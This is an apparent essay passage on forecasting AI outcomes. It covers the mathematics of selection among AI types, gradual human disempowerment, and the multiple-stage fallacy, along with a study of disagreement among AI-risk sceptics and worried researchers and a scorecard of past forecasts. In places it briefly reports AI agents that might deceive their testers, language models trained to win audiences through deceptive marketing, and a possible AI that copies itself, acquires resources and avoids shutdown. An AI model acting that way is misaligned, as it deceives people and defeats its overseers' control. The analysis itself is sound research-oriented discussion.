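A share of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and a share of 50% means even odds. Going from 1% to 50% therefore takes (ln 99)/s years, or about 4.6/s.

| Advantage in growth rate | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 99% |
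|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 46,000 | 92,000 |
| 1% a year | 460 | 920 |
| 10% a year | 46 | 92 |
| 50% a year | 9 | 18 |

The endpoint is the same in every row, but its practical meaning depends on how long it takes to reach. With a 1% annual advantage, a type that starts with a 1% share takes about 460 years to reach half. Laws and technology change too much in that time for anyone to rely on the advantage lasting. With a 50% annual advantage, the same change takes about a decade and could happen before a government agrees on a response.

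Hendrycks argues that selection will act quickly on AI because its speed depends on the number of generations, not years. A type with a 1% advantage per generation takes 460 generations to grow from 1% to 50% of a population. That is 13,800 years for people, at 30 years a generation, but 38 years for AI systems that developers replace every month. Hendrycks imagines AIs that eventually change their own code thousands of times an hour. But changes produce selection only if something sorts the better versions from the worse. If customers need a month to find out which AI serves them better, their choices can't select faster than that.

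If the advantage varies, the sum of the yearly advantages determines how much the odds grow, much as the sum of the yearly hazards determined whether an event was certain to happen. Suppose the advantage is 5% a year for ten years and then halves every decade. The sum is 1, so the odds grow by a factor of only e, or about 2.7. A type that starts at 1% never gets past about 2.7%.

A type's advantage can also shrink as it spreads. Cheats do well among trusting people, but worse among other cheats and people who have learned to watch for them. If their advantage falls to zero once they make up 30% of the population, selection stops increasing their share. Hendrycks notes that stable outcomes in nature often include a mix of deceivers and others. There may not be a single fittest type, because fitness can depend on the environment. Carlsmith gives the example of a shark, which beats a gorilla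 in water but loses to it on land.

### Variation, inheritance and correction

Hendrycks takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems plausibly meet all three, because companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones, and sell some more widely than others.

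This shows that selection acts on AI, but not that it outweighs everything else. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematics of selection, makes the difference clear. Let z be a trait, w the number of successors that an individual has, and w̄ the average of w. The average value of the trait changes in one generation by

Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The first term measures selection and is negative if individuals with more of the trait have fewer successors. The second term measures changes in the trait between an individual and its successors (Δz).

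Suppose half of all AI agents are careful and half are careless. Careful agents average 0.8 successors each, and careless ones average 1.2. Selection alone would reduce the careful share from 50% to 40%. But unlike in nature, developers can correct each generation. If they retrain one in six of the careless agents' successors to be careful, the share stays at 50%.

Hendrycks expects competition to weaken such corrections, because companies that skip them save money and because agents may learn to deceive the people testing them. As evidence, Hendrycks compares two game-playing programs. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, followed rules people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself and played much better, but people can't easily follow its reasoning. This shows that developers will give up transparency for a large gain in performance, but it is weaker evidence that they will drop safety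 measures when doing so gains them little.

Inheritance can fail among people too. Alexander describes a religious movement that calculated how fast it could grow if it started with 2% of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two. It would make up more than half the population after three generations. But the movement admitted in its own literature that many very religious children leave. If 80% left, the movement would shrink by a fifth in each generation.

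### Losing a share or losing everything

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two bleak endpoints. In the first, people copy their minds onto computers and then outsource their arithmetic, their talking and finally their decision-making to specialised modules. Those who outsource the most outcompete the rest, until a rich and clever society contains nobody who is conscious. In the second, minds remain conscious but do nothing except work, because humour, love and play no longer give them a competitive advantage. Bostrom uses these scenarios to show that past progress doesn't guarantee that evolution will keep going in directions we like, and he doesn't predict either one.

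He also notes that "outcompeted" can mean either that a type dies out or that it survives with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. The selection equation describes only shares, and people can get richer while their share shrinks, just as total pay can rise while labour's share of income falls.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment, in the paper's terms, is when people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. To infer the second from the first, we must also assume that the fitter type can buy or seize what people need to live. Bostrom doubts that people could protect their property forever, and he considers even a shrinking share a disaster because of what people could otherwise have done with the resources.

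### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. People have some control through voting and consumer choice, and also because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers. If AI does the work, a government can fund itself by taxing AI profits and has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Each loss of human influence also makes the others harder to reverse, because firms can spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion.

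However, people's bargaining power need not fall in proportion to their share of the work. In the task model with an elasticity of 0.5, output is zero if any task is left undone, so people who did only the last 1% of tasks could still stop the economy by going on strike. They would lose this power once machines could do those tasks too, even badly. The loss might therefore come late and suddenly, and until then a small group of workers might use the power only for their own benefit.

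Jedlička (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026) objects that such scenarios include feedback that speeds up the decline but leave out feedback that slows it. People who see themselves losing power may organise, form parties or fight, and the trend may then split or reverse. Jedlička thinks some of the largest disruptions could come from people reacting to the prospect of advanced AI before it arrives.

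A toy model can represent both views. Let h be people's influence, from 0 to 1, and let p be the pressure to replace them. Suppose that

rate of change of h = h(1 − h) − p

The term h(1 − h) represents resistance. It is zero at first, when people have lost nothing, and peaks at 0.25 when they have lost half their influence. Then it weakens, because people with little influence can't do much. If p is 0.2, influence falls to about 72% and stays there. If p is 0.3, the pressure always exceeds the resistance, so influence falls to zero. Even with p at 0.2, a shock that took influence below about 28% would start a decline that people couldn't stop.

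Jedlička suggests that leaving resistance out of an extrapolation can change its endpoint, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that resistance could come too late. Neither paper estimates how strong the two forces are.

### What holds competition back

Alexander lists four restraints that have kept competition from destroying everything people value: spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and the need to please customers, workers and voters. The table shows how restraints like these can prevent the conditions that the selection argument needs, and how competition might weaken the restraints.

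| Condition | What can break it | How the restraint might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | An early winner shuts out rivals, or a law bans some types | New types arise inside the winner's own system |
| Inheritance | Developers retrain each generation, or people change their minds | Developers who skip the retraining save money |
| A lasting advantage | Resources are plentiful, the fitter type pays a tax, or a value costs little to keep | Fast copying uses up the spare resources |
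| Nobody can change the rules | Governments regulate, or rivals agree to stop | Companies lobby, and countries that regulate fall behind |

Alexander argues that technology will weaken all four restraints. For example, a coffee plantation has to treat its workers well enough to keep them, but only until a robot can pick the beans more cheaply. This is a limit argument in which technology is the variable that grows. Its conclusion assumes that the ability to coordinate grows more slowly than technology does, and Alexander accepts that technology can improve coordination too.

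Of the restraints on competition, spare resources are the most vulnerable to AI. Bostrom notes that average income has risen for two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population. People reproduce slowly and often choose to have few children, whereas digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly. A population that doubles every 48 years, as the world's recently did, would use up a thousandfold surplus in about 480 years, while one that doubles every month would use it up in about ten months. But every copy needs a computer to run on, so the supply of chips limits the number of AIs.

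Bostrom relies on coordination to restrain competition. A government could tax outsourced minds and subsidise conscious ones to remove the conscious ones' disadvantage. But if this slowed the country's growth, selection would reappear among countries. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution permanently. It might be a world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforced itself.

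This is right in the limit, but the time it takes depends on how much the policy slows growth. If the policy lowered annual growth by half a percentage point, a country that started level with its rival would take about 920 years to fall to 1% of their combined output. A ten-point reduction would shorten that to about 46 years. Rich countries have paid for large welfare states for generations while competing with one another. Bostrom warns that a government might drop a policy early because it expects to lose eventually, but it has little reason to do that if it expects to lose in 900 years.

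### Values that cost little to keep

Hendrycks predicts "fitness convergence," in which AIs that can edit their own values end up caring only about spreading, because caring about anything else would put them at a disadvantage. But an agent can care about art and still put all its resources into growth until the competition is over. Carlsmith discusses a general version of this reply, the *strategy-stealing assumption*. Under this assumption, agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals, then use the resources they gain for different ends. If so, good values are not a disadvantage during the competition, and selection doesn't remove them.

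Carlsmith thinks the assumption may fail in important ways. Some agents refuse to lie or steal, have fragile humans to protect, or stop to think while reckless rivals rush ahead. The hardest case is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, whereas an agent that wanted to use the galaxy would not.

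Coordination works less well with locust-like agents than in an arms race. Both sides in an arms race would prefer to spend less on weapons, so an agreement can benefit both. A locust-like agent wants the race itself, so others have nothing to offer it. They would have to prevent such agents from arising or keep them weak. Carlsmith warns that the control this requires could become tyrannical or stop all progress, but he still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of control.

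How much control they would need depends partly on whether an early winner can keep its resources. A type can grow fastest and still not take over if others have already claimed most of the resources and can defend them. A commenter on the talk guessed that there is about an 80% chance that defence beats attack in space, and that ignoring locust-like agents would lose about 20% of the future's value.

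Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that niceness can survive if we assume people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. The selection equation shows that how long it survives can depend on how fast the economy grows. Suppose selfish agents reinvest everything and grow by 10% a year, while nice agents give away 5% of what they would have reinvested and grow by 9.5%. Starting from equal shares, the nice agents take about 920 years to fall to 1%. If AI raised the selfish agents' growth to 100% a year, the same generosity would put the nice agents five percentage points behind, and the fall would take 92 years.

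Even Carlsmith's locusts might keep some of what we value, such as consciousness. Nobody knows whether every mind intelligent enough to model itself is conscious, but if so, competition can't produce the society without consciousness that Bostrom describes.

### Evidence that would decide it

The most useful evidence would measure how large the advantage is and how long it lasts. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* presents an experiment by Batu El and James Zou (2025), who trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing. This supports the claim that competition can reward dishonesty, but it doesn't show whether the advantage would survive lawsuits, regulators and customers who had been deceived before.

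Researchers could also spend several years comparing similar firms, some that keep people in charge of major decisions and some that leave those decisions to AI. If the two groups kept growing at different rates, researchers could use the difference to estimate how long governments had to respond. They would need to account for the possibility that better-run firms adopt AI sooner.

Testing whether the restraints themselves erode is harder, because no state has yet stopped needing its people. Oil-rich states offer a partial test, since their governments depend less on taxing workers. Many are autocracies, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil in the 1960s and has remained one. So institutions that people build while governments need them can outlast some of that need, at least for half a century in a country that still depends on its people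 for most other things.

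## How forecasters should weigh limit arguments

A fitter type of AI could take nine years or 46,000 to spread from 1% to half of the population, and the selection argument would reach the same endpoint either way. To use a limit argument in a forecast, someone has to turn it into the probability of an event by a certain date. One way is to multiply three probabilities and add the chance that the event happens by some other route:

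P(event by the date) = P(endpoint claim is right) × P(nothing blocks it) × P(it arrives in time) + P(other routes)

Each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps holding. For example, P(it arrives in time) is the chance of arrival before the date if the endpoint claim is right and nothing blocks the process.

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that machines will do 99% of today's office tasks by 2045. The forecaster assigns 80% to the claim that economic pressure leads to this outcome, 70% to nothing blocking it, and 40% to it happening by 2045 if both of those hold. Multiplying the three gives about 22%. The table shows how this result changes when a single factor changes.

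| Change | Probability by 2045 |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| The endpoint claim becomes certain | 28% |
| It becomes certain that nothing blocks the process | 32% |
| The chance of timely arrival doubles to 80% | 45% |

Even proving the endpoint claim would raise this forecaster's estimate by only about six percentage points. Evidence about timing would be more informative, because timely arrival has the lowest of the three probabilities. Someone who gave the endpoint claim 10% and timely arrival 90% would learn more from arguments about the endpoint.

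Other routes to the same outcome add to its probability. For instance, a government might automate offices for military reasons even if ordinary firms had little to gain. If there is a 5% chance of this when the main route fails, the total rises from 22% to 26%.

### The objection to multiplying

Yudkowsky argues that multiplying the probabilities of many stages makes almost anything look unlikely, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, he had a 25% chance of passing the other two by Silver's estimates, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

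One problem with multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is that passing one stage is evidence about the next. A candidate who survives four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought. If the chances of passing six stages were 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 90%, the chance of passing all six would be 14%. People also forget that there may be several ways to reach a stage. They avoid extreme probabilities too, which can change the result a lot, since ten stages at 80% each give 11%, while ten at 95% give 60%.

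Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people for later revival, will work. Kaufman replied that his estimate already used conditional probabilities and that the other routes people had suggested were much less likely. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he defends the method because it makes people think through the steps and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to go more smoothly than they do.

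People can also err in the other direction by failing to multiply the probabilities of the steps at all, which van Gelder (2016) discusses in *The Multi-Stage Fallacy and the 10 Lock Problem*. A thief with a 90% chance of opening each of ten locks has only a 35% chance of opening all ten. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how a long list of alternative routes can inflate a probability estimate. If someone gives each of ten independent routes a 5% chance, the chance that at least one works is 40%. If the true figure for each is 1%, the combined chance is under 10%.

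Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is valid if every stage is necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier stages, so the errors are in the inputs. A forecaster can guard against them by using few stages and by imagining, before estimating each one, that the earlier ones have already happened. In the office example, if machines could do all the work and no law had stopped them, AI would probably have improved quickly, and the chance of arrival by 2045 should reflect that. It also helps to estimate the final probability directly and investigate if it differs a lot from the product.

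### Why an undated argument can't choose between dates

Bayes' rule shows how far an argument should move a forecast. To compare two hypotheses, we multiply their prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If the evidence is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening in five years, a 40% chance of happening in 500 years and a 50% chance of never happening. The forecaster then hears a convincing argument that the event is bound to happen. Such an argument is, say, four times as likely to exist if the event will happen as if it won't, but equally likely whether the event is five or 500 years away.

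Suppose the forecaster also watches some measure of progress for a year. The measure has an 80% chance of doubling if the event is five years away, and a 20% chance otherwise.

| | In 5 years | In 500 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| After the argument | 16% | 64% | 20% |
| If the measure then doubles | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| If it doesn't double | 5% | 73% | 23% |

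The argument makes the near date more likely, but only by making "never" less likely. The distant date is still four times as probable as the near one, so even if the argument ruled out "never", the near date could not rise above 20%. The measurement does change the odds between the dates, because the two dates imply different results.

A forecaster whose theory fits any sequence of events before the endpoint can still be right about the endpoint, but has no grounds for expecting it early rather than late.

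### A study of people who disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with very different views of AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reported the results. Eleven participants were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, who have outstanding records at predicting world events. The other eleven were researchers worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

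The participants debated online and in video calls. They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would come by 2030 and would change their risk estimates as much as possible. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Some of that fall came from outside the debate, since three of the six people who lowered their estimates cited how governments and the public were responding to AI.

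The groups were much closer on some other questions. In the table, "severe harm" means that AI causes extinction, halves the population or reduces average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI that capable exists by 2100, but people don't use it widely | 20.4% | 4% |
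| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe harm between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Severe harm between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Severe harm at any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

These are medians of separate answers, so the figures for the three periods don't add up to the total. They still show a large disagreement about rates. The groups gave almost the same chance of very capable AI this century, but their dates for when AI would become the dominant force were 405 years apart. Three of the eleven sceptics said AI would never become dominant. Sceptics expected delays from robotics, slow adoption and a long tail of tasks that need people.

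The groups disagreed about more than rates. The worried group's estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. Its estimate for severe harm was less than five times theirs by 2100 and 1.3 times theirs over 1,000 years. In relative terms, asking about less extreme harm narrowed the gap far more than allowing more time did. The groups also disagreed about which goals an advanced AI would have, and allowing more time doesn't settle that question. Sceptics thought that few of the possible goals would favour killing everyone, while many in the worried group thought that most would.

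One worried participant observed that the groups also tended to multiply probabilities for opposite outcomes. Sceptics listed what must go wrong for people to die out, and the worried group listed what must go right for them to survive. If each list has five items, each with a 70% chance, the first method gives a 17% chance of extinction and the second gives 83%. A forecaster who tries both will see that at least one list is wrong.

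The crux that would most reduce disagreement between pairs of opponents was whether METR or a similar group would find, by the end of 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, but would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median worried participant gave it a 25% chance, and would lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to about 23% if it did not. Both sides had therefore named an observation that should change their minds, although for a typical pair the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

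A crux doesn't help if people disagree about what its outcome would imply. Participants also considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Ten thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that AI had become dangerously powerful, and others as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

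The study was small, and the organisers chose participants because they disagreed with each other. Most research on forecasting skill covers predictions up to two years ahead, so nobody knows how well anyone can predict the year 3023, as participants on both sides acknowledged.

### How forecasts have fared

Forecasts about the next few years can be checked, and most forecasts of AI progress have underestimated it. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they predicted for six months ahead took six to 18 months.

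| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026, by Todd's count |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054 | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 | September 2026 |

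The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems in mathematics, each with a prize of a million dollars. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that experts gave a median 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. They were more optimistic than respondents to the 2024 survey. An easier milestone had already surprised forecasters. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

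These misses are less independent than they look, because one unexpected speed-up could have caused them all. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between that trend and the older one. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

A surprise can also lead a forecaster to overcorrect. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November figure was up to 27 hours, so the January forecast looks better so far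 than the correction, though this isn't a clean test because METR's figure comes from harder tasks.

The most systematic recent forecast of a distant endpoint comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
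- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. However, both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median member of each group gave that an 80% chance. For experts, the chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it doesn't pass 50% until around 2057.

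The panel's short-term forecasts suggest that these dates may be too late. Experts expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The median expert expected eight hours by 2030, but a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow from 3.1 hours to eight in about five months.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect an important milestone much sooner. They think a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would rather have than the best human research team working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027. This doesn't directly contradict the panel, because AI could reach that level in research before it masters every office job. They also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, which sets part of P(nothing blocks it) to 1. If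 the chance of arrival in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall probability is 45%.

### What progress on measured tasks can confirm

Fast progress on benchmarks is good evidence that machines will be able to do every mental task, but almost no evidence about whether they will do those tasks, whether wages will collapse or whether an AI will resist shutdown. Someone who expects AI to remain an obedient tool can predict the same benchmark scores as someone who expects it to take over, so the likelihood ratio of those scores under the two views is close to 1.

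Even for feasibility, the measure being extrapolated can be only loosely related to the endpoint. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had used time horizons to forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they concluded that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, which is harder to measure but closer to what they want to predict.

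### Whether "AI is different" answers every objection

Past technologies took decades to spread, created new jobs and never caused human extinction, so some people expect the same of AI. A common reply is that AI is different because it could eventually do anything a person can. Critics object that this reply can be used to dismiss any base rate (the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases). They say its proponents can answer that a sufficiently intelligent system could get around any obstacle, and that nothing we observe about today's AI counts against a claim about a far more capable one.

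The objection is fair when the difference is vague. But base rates have a similar weakness, because someone has to choose which past cases are similar. In Rosenberg and colleagues' adversarial collaboration, both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Sceptics thought it extraordinary to expect the extinction of a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Worried participants thought it extraordinary to expect people to remain safe alongside something more intelligent, since the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents.

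Sometimes AI does differ from the earlier technologies it is compared with. Electricity never automated all mental work because it had no way to do so, whereas developers can train AI on one kind of mental task after another. The history of electricity is therefore weak evidence that AI won't automate all mental work, but better evidence about how long factories and offices take to reorganise around a new technology.

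Anyone who claims that AI is different should therefore say what the difference is, which of the three probabilities it changes, and what observation would show that the difference doesn't matter. For example, people can copy an AI in minutes, which is a reason to expect it to spread faster than human experts could, but not a reason to think that governments can't ban it.

Rejecting a base rate doesn't establish the opposite conclusion. Suppose past technologies suggest a 1% chance of some disaster. A forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is too different for that figure to apply, and would put the risk at 40% if it is. The overall estimate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40%, or about 13%. This is far enough above the base rate that a sceptic can't ignore the possibility that AI is different, but it is still far below 40%, and the forecaster needs a separate argument for the 40% figure.

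### When a distant limit should guide action

A low probability of reaching an endpoint soon can still justify acting now if preparation takes a long time. Suppose a country needs 13 years to make its tax system less dependent on wages. If it starts at the end of 2026, it finishes in 2039, and the chance that AGI comes first is about 20% by the expert panel's figures. If it waits until 2037 to start, that chance rises to 40%. Waiting would make more sense if the preparation took only two years, because the government could first see how quickly AI was improving.

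Outcomes that nobody can reverse also deserve more weight. If a mistake does one unit of harm a year and people can fix it in five years, the total is five units. If it would last 1,000 years, even a 1% chance of it means an expected harm of ten units. This is a reason to prefer choices that leave people able to change course, but not always a reason for caution about technology, since a permanent worldwide ban could be hard to reverse too.

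Finally, a precaution that requires little sacrifice may be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. It would be worth sacrificing up to 0.06% of what a catastrophe would destroy if the risk is 0.12%, as the sceptics estimate, and up to 10% if the risk is 20%, as the worried group estimates. Both groups should accept the precaution if the sacrifice is 0.01%, and their disagreement matters only if it is between 0.06% and 10%. One sceptic in the study said that a 1% chance of most people dying calls for the same policies as a 25% chance. That is reasonable for measures that require little sacrifice, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, but not for something as drastic as giving up advanced AI altogether.

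Even a small precaution against a distant danger needs some evidence that sets that danger apart from the countless others people can imagine, such as a measured trend towards it or a mechanism that researchers have already seen at work on a small scale. Without that requirement, small precautions could add up to more than anyone can spare. Taking one against each of 10,000 dangers, with each using 0.01% of all available resources, would use up everything.
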